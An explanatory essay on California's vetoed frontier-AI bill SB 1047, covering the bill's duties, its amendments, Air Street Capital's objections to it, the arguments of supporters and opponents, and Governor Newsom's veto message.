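# Nathan Benaich on California's SB 1047 and US state AI legislation

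## Who is Nathan Benaich, and what would SB 1047 have done?

Nathan Benaich is an investor who founded Air Street Capital, which puts venture capital into artificial intelligence companies, and he runs it as general partner. He studied biology at Williams College and then at Cambridge, where, according to his biography in Hidden Forces' *Investing on the Front Lines of the AI Arms Race*, he earned an M.Phil. and a Ph.D. in computational and experimental cancer research. He had planned to become a physician-scientist, but he told the interviewer in Raging Capital Ventures' *Nathan Benaich, Air Street Capital* (2024) that he grew more interested in startups outside biotech during his doctorate. He has invested both in biotech and in other technology companies. A speaker biography, MIT Technology Review's *Nathan Benaich*, lists the AI video company Synthesia and the protein-design company Profluent.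 A later one, HumanX's *The AI Stage Takes Europe*, adds the voice company ElevenLabs, the self-driving company Wayve and Crusoe, which builds and runs data centres for AI. Air Street has also backed Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generating models that has released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Benaich therefore has a financial stake in how governments regulate AI developers, particularly in rules on open release.

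He also writes the State of AI Report, a free annual slide deck on AI research, industry, politics and safety. Its site names him and Air Street as the author of the 2024 edition, published on 10 October 2024. Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which Benaich and his collaborators grade in the following edition. Readers can check the grades because the forecasts were published a year earlier. Essays appear separately through Air Street Press, the firm's publishing arm. On its podcast page, Benaich puts policy work alongside portfolio news and includes "campaigning for policy change" among the firm's activities. The essays often use "we" to mean the firm, so an Air Street position is not always a statement by Benaich in his own name.

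In 2024 Air Street argued against California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Both houses of the state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it never took effect. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) explained that most state AI laws of the period dealt with what AI systems produce: Utah required disclosure that a chatbot was synthetic, and Colorado required developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies build the models.

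### Why a state bill mattered outside the state

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "developer" as a person that performs the initial training of a covered model, and a "person" as almost any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Neither definition mentions the location of a developer's headquarters or computers. A California court would need a connection between the developer and the state to hear a case, but a company that sells Californians access to its models has one, as did the many leading developers based in California.

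The bill's effect would have reached beyond California because several of its duties applied before training began, and a developer normally trains one large model for all its markets. A laboratory in London or Paris that wanted Californian customers would have needed a safety plan in place before it started training, and customers everywhere would then have used the model built under that plan. Under one clause, the bill would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it (displaced state law on the same subject). Kohler reported that Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who introduced the bill, said he would welcome a strong federal law that did so.

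### Which models and which harms

Until 1 January 2027, the bill would have treated a model as a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (its training compute) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started. The bill defined a "computing cluster" as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that just met this definition would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its full theoretical speed, and real training runs are slower.

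The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that the compute figure mirrors the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the cost figure was meant to exclude models from small companies. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the compute figure by regulation, but not the $100 million figure, which rose only with inflation. Because both conditions had to hold, a model could pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill if computing had become cheap enough.

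A model could also be covered through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Copies and lesser modifications counted as "covered model derivatives", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The drafting was untidy, since on a literal reading a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Even so, the original developer's safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications.

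The duties all turned on "critical harm", which the bill defined under four heads:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
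- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm caused by a larger piece of software if the covered model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. The bill did not cover misinformation, bias or job losses unless they were severe enough to fall under the fourth category.

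### What a developer would have had to do

Before training, the developer had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity, including protection against well-resourced attackers who might steal or tamper with the model. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its protections, how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Named senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the developer had to review the protocol every year. It had to publish a copy and send the same copy to the state attorney general, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

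The bill let companies decide what the tests would contain and specified no benchmark or pass mark. It required them to have a plan, publish it and carry it out as written.

Before training a covered model, the developer also had to be able to promptly stop the training and the operation of any covered model or derivative under its control. It had to consider, as appropriate, that a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

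The bill set further duties that a developer had to meet before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. The strictest rule in the bill barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it internally for ordinary business, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

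From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had complied with the bill and how well its internal controls worked. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's first release or wider use.

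Developers would also have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through theft or escape of the model's parameters, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use to cause such harm, or model behaviour that no user had requested.

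The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep records on them and be able to cut them off. Crusoe, a company later in Air Street's portfolio, operates such clusters. The bill would have protected employees of developers and their contractors who took concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, even if the company had broken no law.

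### The attorney general's powers and the penalties

The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing for an injunction, damages and, where existing California law allowed them, punitive damages. The largest fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could seek these fines only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that had only filed a poor plan might face an injunction but not one of these fines. Cluster operators and auditors faced smaller fines, which started at no more than $50,000 and could reach $10 million for a set of related violations.

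To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its plan, how closely it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. No single factor would be decisive, so a developer could follow its plan exactly and still lose if the plan was poor by industry standards.

### From introduction to final passage

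Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1 according to its Wikipedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Legislators amended it heavily in August. According to the official final text, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate, which had to approve the amended version, passed it on 29 August. The text omits the vote counts, which Wikipedia lists as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. The Assembly count is less certain because other accounts differ. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

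Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about wording that was no longer in the bill by the final votes. The table compares the version Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), with the version that reached the governor.

| | Introduced, 7 February 2024 | Final, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024", or a model expected to have "similar performance on benchmarks" | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", at a computing cost that "exceeds one hundred million dollars"; no performance test |
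| Standard of care | A protocol that "provides reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or the critical harms they could cause | A duty to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| Perjury | "a certification under penalty of perjury that specifies the basis" for judging a model safe | No perjury clause; a signed "statement of compliance" |
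| Oversight body | "The Frontier Model Division is hereby created within the Department of Technology" | "There is hereby established the Board of Frontier Models" |

The change to the coverage test mattered most for smaller companies. The first version would have covered a cheap model that matched the performance of a 10^26 model, so more models would have come under the bill as training methods improved. The final version dropped the performance test and added the cost floor. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, Wiener had already agreed to remove the words "in 2024", which had stayed in the March draft by mistake.

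"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts have long applied. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* judged that the change would probably result in "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". It also describes how critics presented the perjury clause as a way to jail developers for mistakes. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest error would not have qualified. The August amendments removed the clause anyway.

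The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed companies' certifications, issued safety standards, accredited outside certifiers and charged fees to fund its work. The nine-member board in the final bill would have had the narrower job of approving regulations and guidance that the Government Operations Agency drafted. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the open-source community and one from the AI industry, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four.

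The table omits two further changes. The introduced bill centered on a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, even after others had modified the model. Developers who could not make that finding before training had to meet the full set of duties, and could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final bill dropped the determination and applied its duties to every covered model. It also dropped the ban on starting training, but kept the introduced bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

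The legislature also narrowed the shutdown duty. The first definition of a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", which left unclear whether a developer had to be able to switch off models that others had downloaded. The final definition covered only models "controlled by a developer", which excluded downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The duty to install safeguards before release had no such limit, and a developer that published its model's parameters would still have had to take reasonable care over what other people's copies might do.

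## Why did Air Street oppose SB 1047, and do its objections hold?

Air Street set out its case in *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, an essay published on Air Street Press between 2 and 8 June 2024. The date range comes from an archived copy of Benaich's podcast page from 8 June, which lists the essay above the 2 June newsletter. The essay has no byline and uses "we" throughout, so it represents the firm's position.

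Benaich and his colleague Alex Chalmers signed Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2024), the June issue of a monthly newsletter that the essay calls the "Guide to AI". They described SB 1047 as a textbook case of a narrow idea of safety harming competition. They argued that the coverage test could catch the wrong models and that developers of open-source models could not comply with the shutdown rule. The essay repeated the coverage argument almost word for word. It added that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse, would have to prove things nobody can prove, and would face higher costs in a more centralised industry. Air Street also feared that other jurisdictions would copy the bill.

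Both pieces criticized the May draft. On 5 June the legislature rewrote the test for which models the bill covered, and it rewrote much of the rest over the summer. Those amendments resolved the objection about coverage and weakened the complaints about proof and liability. They did not settle what a developer would have to do before publishing a very powerful open-weight model.

### Could the bill have caught small models?

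Air Street quoted a clause that covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It objected that compute and performance are different things, a point it credited to Rohan Pandey of ReworkdAI. Someone could train a large model badly, and its poor performance would then become the threshold for covering other models. Air Street suggested that a developer might release such a model innocently, because it wanted one that runs on ordinary hardware, as Meta did with Llama 3, or that a large company might do so cynically, to bring its competitors under the bill.

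*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites an estimate by analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $155 million in 2024. Suppose that one developer spends slightly more than that but uses poor data, and gets a model that scores 70 on a standard benchmark when competent training would have produced an 85. A rival spends a fifth as much, trains its model well and scores 72.

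| Hypothetical model | Operations | Training cost | Score | Version Air Street quoted | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly trained large model | Just over 10^26 | About $155 million | 70 | Covered | Covered |
| Cheaper rival | 2 × 10^25 | About $31 million | 72 | Covered, if the bad model sets the bar | Not covered: fails both the compute and the cost condition |

The result in the table depends on which model is used for comparison. The draft bill referred only to "an" artificial intelligence model trained with more than 10^26 operations, without specifying a good, bad or typical one. The phrase "reasonably be expected" points towards a typical one, and the rival would not have been covered if compared with a typical score of 85. Air Street also left out the end of the clause, which called for assessment by benchmarks commonly used for leading models. A company that tried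 the cynical strategy would have spent $155 million on a bad model without knowing whether a court would accept it as the comparison.

Even so, the clause was poorly drafted, and a small developer could not have been sure how it applied to them. Benaich and Chalmers had another reason to be suspicious. They wrote in the Air Street Press newsletter that the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, had earlier called for a ban on models scoring above 70 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

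The California Legislature's 5 June version of the bill removed the performance test and added the $100 million cost floor. These changes fully met the objection three days after the newsletter came out, and possibly before the essay did.

The new test had the opposite weakness, because computing keeps getting cheaper. The analysts cited in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* projected that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $31 million by 2029. At that price, a developer would need about 3.2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, before the bill's adjustment for inflation. The article also reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. The bill would therefore not have covered one of the leading models of its day.

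### Would developers have had to prove a negative?

Air Street complained that developers would have to show there was "no way" a model could make it easier to cause $500 million in damage. The firm thought this impossible to quantify and said that search engines and well-stocked libraries would have trouble meeting the same standard. Other critics had similar concerns. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that nobody can easily guarantee that people will not misuse a general-purpose tool. In The Batch's *The AI PC Arrives, OpenAI Used for Disinformation* (2024), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng called the bill's "hazardous capability" designation unreasonable.

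The May draft of SB 1047 gave Air Street grounds to object because it required developers to make a claim about what their models could not do, whether or not they sought an exemption. To qualify for the "limited duty exemption", which replaced the introduced bill's positive safety determination, a developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The exemption was optional, but a developer without it needed a safety protocol naming test results that would exclude the same possibility.

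Air Street nevertheless overstated the standard. "Reasonably exclude" is weaker than "no way", and the 5 June version softened the standard to "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". The $500 million figure also applied only to the critical harms listed in the bill.

The remark about libraries left out a comparison already in the bill. A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". If a person could do the same damage using a library or a search engine, the model's help would not have met that definition, even if it made the task slightly more convenient.

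The final text replaced this comparison with the requirement that a model "materially" enable the harm and with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The exclusion left one hard case, because a model, unlike a library, can collect scattered public facts, turn them into a plan and correct the user's mistakes along the way. A court would have had to decide whether such advice was already publicly accessible.

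An analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed eliminating the exemption, and the final bill required reasonable care instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under this standard nobody ever has to "prove" anything or prevent every harm. He was right about the legal standard, and the amendments removed the requirement for near-impossible proof. But a developer still had to judge, before release, whether an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Rare, extreme risks are difficult to measure, and the bill gave no figure for "unreasonable".

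### Who would have answered for misuse?

Air Street Press said the bill's liability rules would make developers "responsible for misuse of their models". The final bill was narrower. The state would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, most of which required reasonable care. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. Using a chatbot to defraud a pensioner would not have made its developer liable under SB 1047, because the harm would have been far too small.

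Defenders of the bill added that careless developers were already liable. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape it, told 80,000 Hours that the common law has no exception for harm caused by a computer. He thought companies were generalising from Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Mowshowitz predicted that a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe would lose heavily in court with or without SB 1047. He thought the bill mainly added a clear right for the attorney general to sue and a written safety plan that a court could examine.

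That is a good answer to the idea that SB 1047 invented liability for software, but it is less convincing on how much the bill would have changed in practice. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer could argue that the criminal who misused the model caused the harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard in advance against materially enabling such harm, making that defence harder to sustain. The amendments therefore weakened Air Street's objection but did not remove it.

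Responsibility for modified models was a problem. In the 5 June version, a modified model stopped counting as the original developer's derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The final bill replaced that share with fixed thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. At the 2024 price in the worked example, that many operations would have cost about $47 million, far more than the $10 million emphasised in Mowshowitz's short summary of the bill. Someone else could therefore have spent tens of millions of dollars altering a model without taking over responsibility for it. At the price projected for 2029, the same computing would cost about $9 million, so the $10 million threshold would matter more.

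### Costs and centralisation

Air Street expected the bill to raise developers' costs and concentrate the industry, but the essay contains no estimate of either effect. The final bill placed the direct costs of audits, testing and paperwork on companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model. LawAI (2025), a legal research group, argued that very few startups have budgets that large, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan.

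The bill could still have covered a few startups. The June newsletter reported that H Company, a new French developer, had raised $220 million in its first funding round, and that Elon Musk's xAI had raised $6 billion. A company like H could have crossed the bill's threshold with one ambitious training run, and fixed compliance costs would burden it more than Google. But the rules would have imposed no direct costs on most startups, and some of the largest companies did not see them as an advantage. Meta and Google still opposed the bill in late August, according to Air Street Press.

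The bill also contained a measure against concentration that Air Street did not discuss. It would have set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster meant to give researchers and others more access to computing. The California Legislature made this part conditional on money in a later budget, so the final bill promised only a plan for the cluster. The more serious risk of centralisation came from the bill's effect on open-weight models, because many small companies build on models that larger ones train and give away.

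### The dispute over open-weight models

Benaich and Chalmers wrote in June that every covered model would need "a remote kill switch" and that its developer would have to be able to delete all copies. No developer can delete every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. The bill's first definition of a shutdown was vague enough to give their reading some basis, but it was about stopping a model from operating and did not mention deletion.

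The 5 June version limited the duty to machines held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models obtained under a standard licence without individual negotiation, as open-weight models usually are. The final text excluded downloaded copies altogether. The amendments fully met this objection, and the essay, published after the newsletter, does not repeat it. Mowshowitz remarked that open models had ended up with a special exemption, and that they can be dangerous partly because they cannot be recalled.

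Other critics thought the bill would still discourage open release. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a mid-June article from Answer.AI, argued that the bill's effect would be very different from what Senator Wiener seemed to intend. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, had commented on the bill with the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face. On 30 August, after the final vote, Mozilla (2024) was still warning of "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reported in *California's Approach to AI Governance* that most of the companies the bill would have covered had major reservations, including a fear that compliance would become nearly impossible after a public release.

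This worry survived the amendments, and it is stronger than the claim about the kill switch. Suppose a covered model refuses dangerous requests, but testers find that they can easily remove the refusals. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair weaknesses. A company that publishes the parameters loses all three abilities. The bill would have required both to take reasonable care and to account for the removal of safeguards in their tests. The open developer would have had to satisfy itself that the model was acceptably safe with its refusals gone. For a sufficiently capable model, publishing the parameters and still complying might have been impossible.

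Supporters could reply that the bill ought to work this way, because a developer should not release a model if tests show that making it freely available would help someone kill thousands of people. Few opponents defended release in that situation. The case is harder when the tests are inconclusive. A company that could be sued after a disaster, but faced no penalty for keeping its model closed, would have had good reason to keep it closed. That would also have denied the model to people who posed no danger.

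The $100 million condition does not answer this point, because it protects small companies only as developers, not as users. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that startups, academic researchers and people who want to run models on their own devices depend on such releases. None of them would have had to file a safety plan, but they could have lost access to a future model if Meta had decided publishing it was too risky.

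The size of that loss is uncertain because it would have depended on how dangerous future models became and how cautiously their developers read "reasonable care". In *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, written about an earlier draft, Mowshowitz argued that the bill would cover no open model then in existence, but accepted that it might overreach by accident. Air Street was right that the bill put open release at a disadvantage, but it did not show that the bill would have stopped open-weight research in general. Most such research uses models far below the final threshold.

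Benaich and Chalmers returned to the bill in their newsletter of 31 August, when it was close to reaching the governor. They recalled their earlier assessment and summarised the main amendments. They noted that Anthropic had come round "rather grudgingly" and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, wanted the bill dropped. They did not repeat their objections or say which ones the amendments had addressed.

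## Why did Air Street think the bill's opponents were arguing badly, and what did the veto show?

Air Street's June essay is mostly about the campaign against SB 1047, not the bill itself. Air Street Press thought its side kept losing policy fights through avoidable mistakes, and wanted it to learn from the people who were winning.

### What the safety groups did well

Air Street thought safety groups had done more than benefit from the panic of 2023, when well-known figures in technology warned that AI might cause human extinction. Fear had made politicians interested in regulating AI, but it had not given them anything to enact. A legislator faced with large language models would struggle to picture how the harm might happen, would not know how to regulate it, and would worry about losing the economic benefits. Safety groups offered a definite proposal that sounded technical and cautious.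 They had the support of famous scientists and a network of think tanks that published research and did not look like lobbyists. Air Street called this "good public affairs work" and denied that it was evidence of a conspiracy.

Air Street did accuse the groups of misleading policymakers on one point. They often said their rules would affect only a tiny fraction of AI models, which Air Street considered technically true but deceptive. A ban on every model more powerful than Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, would leave almost all the world's models alone, but it would take away a large share of the capable ones that researchers and companies use. Air Street credited the point to 1a3orn, an anonymous writer who had argued that several of these groups, including the Center for AI Safety, in effect wanted to ban the release of many open models.

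The complaint fits SB 1047 less well, because the bill did not ban any class of model. It would still have covered more models as developers trained larger ones, and those would probably have been among the most widely used. Air Street was right that legislators learn more from the share of use a bill affects than from the share of models, but it did not estimate the share of use for SB 1047.

### The regulatory capture argument

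The opponents' favourite argument was regulatory capture, in which firms shape the regulation meant to restrain them. They argued that large AI companies were exploiting the panic to obtain expensive rules that would kill off open source and burden smaller rivals. Air Street accepted that companies attempt capture whenever they can, but doubted that big technology firms had been much good at it. Its example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which may give large companies some advantage over small ones. Air Street thought the large companies would still have killed the law if they could, because it brought them permanently higher legal bills, fines running into billions and worse products. They had lobbied hard mainly to limit the damage.

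Air Street also expected the capture argument to fail with legislators even where it was true. The case for regulation is short and intuitive, whereas an opponent who alleges capture must explain how the industry works. The allegation also implies that allies have fooled the legislators, or that regulators are easy to manipulate. It did not fit SB 1047 either, because the big companies had not lobbied for the bill.

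By late August OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Their opposition is good evidence that they had not plotted to pass it, but a company can oppose a law and still suffer less from it than its smaller competitors do, as Air Street had said of the GDPR. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which sided with the bill's supporters, therefore went too far when it said the companies' opposition proved the capture theory "exactly wrong".

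Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the House of Representatives, also used a version of the argument when they wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly on 19 August. They warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulatory process to protect their power. This version doesn't imply that anyone was duped, an insult that Air Street thought would put legislators off.

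### Should governments regulate uses instead?

Air Street preferred another common argument, that governments should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the technology itself. This argument was short and partly true, didn't depend on attacking anyone's motives, and included an alternative for legislators to pursue. Andrew Ng used it in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, where he called the bill's focus on technology "a fundamental mistake". But Air Street thought the argument failed outside AI, because governments regulate radio frequencies, internal combustion engines and encryption standards as technologies, without waiting to see what each user does with them.

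These examples show only that such rules are not wrong in principle. An inspector can measure an engine's emissions, but in 2024 there was no agreed test of whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties. Lofgren and Eshoo made the lack of such a test one of their main objections to the bill.

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered a better reason to put duties on developers. It argued that courts do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The comparison is less helpful for open-weight models, because their users can remove the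 refusals.

### What Air Street told opponents to do

Air Street thought the bill's opponents argued badly because they spent too much time on X (formerly Twitter). People there mostly talked to others who agreed with them and already knew the subject, so they rarely met the other side's best arguments or had to explain themselves to an outsider. They felt they were influencing policy when they usually were not. Their slogans about accelerating technology might motivate engineers, but they frightened politicians who were already nervous about AI. Talking to governments was left to individual researchers and start-ups with little reach, and to companies such as Meta, which policymakers distrusted.

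The essay gives six recommendations:

- Stop discussing safety advocates' motives, and answer their best arguments as if they were sincere.
- Do not waste time on people who want to halt AI development, who are prolific on X but marginal elsewhere.
- Collect data and examples that put a human face on the costs. Air Street had gathered the experiences of hundreds of founders for an earlier campaign on the terms universities impose on companies founded from their research.
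- Move beyond X and write the reports, op-eds and explanatory material that officials read.
- Make a tangible case by naming research that a law would prevent, or a way in which it would make a founder's life harder.
- Propose alternatives, because legislators would rather do something than nothing.

Air Street did not expect to stop all AI safety regulation. Its example of success was Mistral, a French AI developer that hired a former French digital minister as an adviser and lobbied the EU into softening the AI Act's rules on open-source models.

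Air Street did not follow all of this advice itself. In its case against SB 1047, it named no start-up the bill would have harmed and no research project it would have prevented. It gave one sentence to alternatives, which were to build up regulators' expertise, clarify difficult legal questions such as liability, or concentrate on high-risk applications that existing rules do not cover well. The last is close to the "regulate uses" position it had just criticised.

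### Who supported the bill

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, observed that the two sides generally shared objectives but disagreed about how likely and how imminent the harms were. The bill's three sponsors thought the danger was close enough to act on. Their statements appear in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. Economic Security California Action said that voters did not trust companies to put safety first. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, argued that young people would have to live with any damage AI caused.

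Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, also backed the bill. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" to balancing the benefits and risks, and wanted legislation with "real teeth". Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, posted on X in late August that it was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass the bill. His reason was that governments regulate other products that may endanger the public.

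In July, Anthropic did not support the bill, and it promised its support only if the legislature accepted all its amendments. It wanted the state to make companies publish safety plans and be honest about them, but not to judge a plan's content before any harm had occurred. It thought a developer should share the liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The legislature accepted many of the proposed changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had proposed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but added that the company was "not certain of this". He liked the requirement for honest safety plans and the link between a plan's quality and the developer's liability. He still worried about the auditors' unclear role, the attorney general's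 power to seek an injunction before any harm, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In the letter, he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

### Who opposed it

OpenAI (2024) sent its objections to Wiener on the same day. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which the federal government should handle, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Google also wrote to him with concerns. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* attributed all three companies' opposition to fear that the bill would hamper innovation.

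Investors shared that fear. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against the bill, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which accused the firm of making several false claims about the text. The start-up investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would devastate open source, an objection the June amendments had already dealt with.

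Nancy Pelosi called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Eight other California Democrats in the House had written to Newsom on 15 August with serious concerns, and Lofgren and Eshoo followed up after the amendments. They thought there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law, and that controlling the physical materials for weapons would work better. They also argued that Californians could download a dangerous model that a developer had published in another state, but they underestimated how far the bill reached beyond California. They supported its whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing.

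By September the opponents had done much of what Air Street recommended, writing to the governor in coalitions, working through members of Congress and publishing op-eds. They had not given up stunts entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto. There is no sign that any of them acted because of Air Street's essay.

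### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's test for which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those it covered, or more so, and he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

His second objection was that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. By his reasoning, a large model that summarises office emails would face heavy duties, while a small one that helps a hospital choose treatments would face none. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI capabilities were developing.

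Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments, including that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. So OpenAI's main objection did not persuade him, or at least he did not want to rely on it.

The veto supports much of Air Street's assessment, which judged arguments partly by whether they would persuade policymakers. Newsom's second objection was close to the "regulate uses" argument, which Air Street had rated above the claim of regulatory capture. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, had made the same complaint in a coalition letter to him in August, writing that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Newsom did not allege capture or attack the motives of the bill's supporters. As alternatives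 to the bill, he pointed to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days and promised further work with experts and the legislature.

Newsom's veto gave less support to Air Street's own objections to the bill. He did not mention open-source models, liability for misuse or the difficulty of proving a negative. The two came closest on the coverage test, where both complained that the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. But Air Street feared that the test would catch small models, while Newsom complained that it would miss them.

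Air Street was right to call the argument about deployment incomplete, even though a version of it appeared in Newsom's veto message. Astral Codex Ten reported one supporter's charitable reading of the veto, that Newsom wanted to regulate finished applications, and replied with an example. If Meta released a model and al-Qaeda adapted it for terrorism, a rule for the final user would have to bind al-Qaeda, which would not obey it. Rules on use suit a hospital or an employer, which the state can identify and inspect, but they do little about a criminal with a copy of the model. SB 1047 was mostly about harms of that kind. Lofgren and Eshoo's proposal to control physical materials partly answers this problem for biological and chemical weapons, but a cyberattack requires no such materials.

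### Lobbying or substance?

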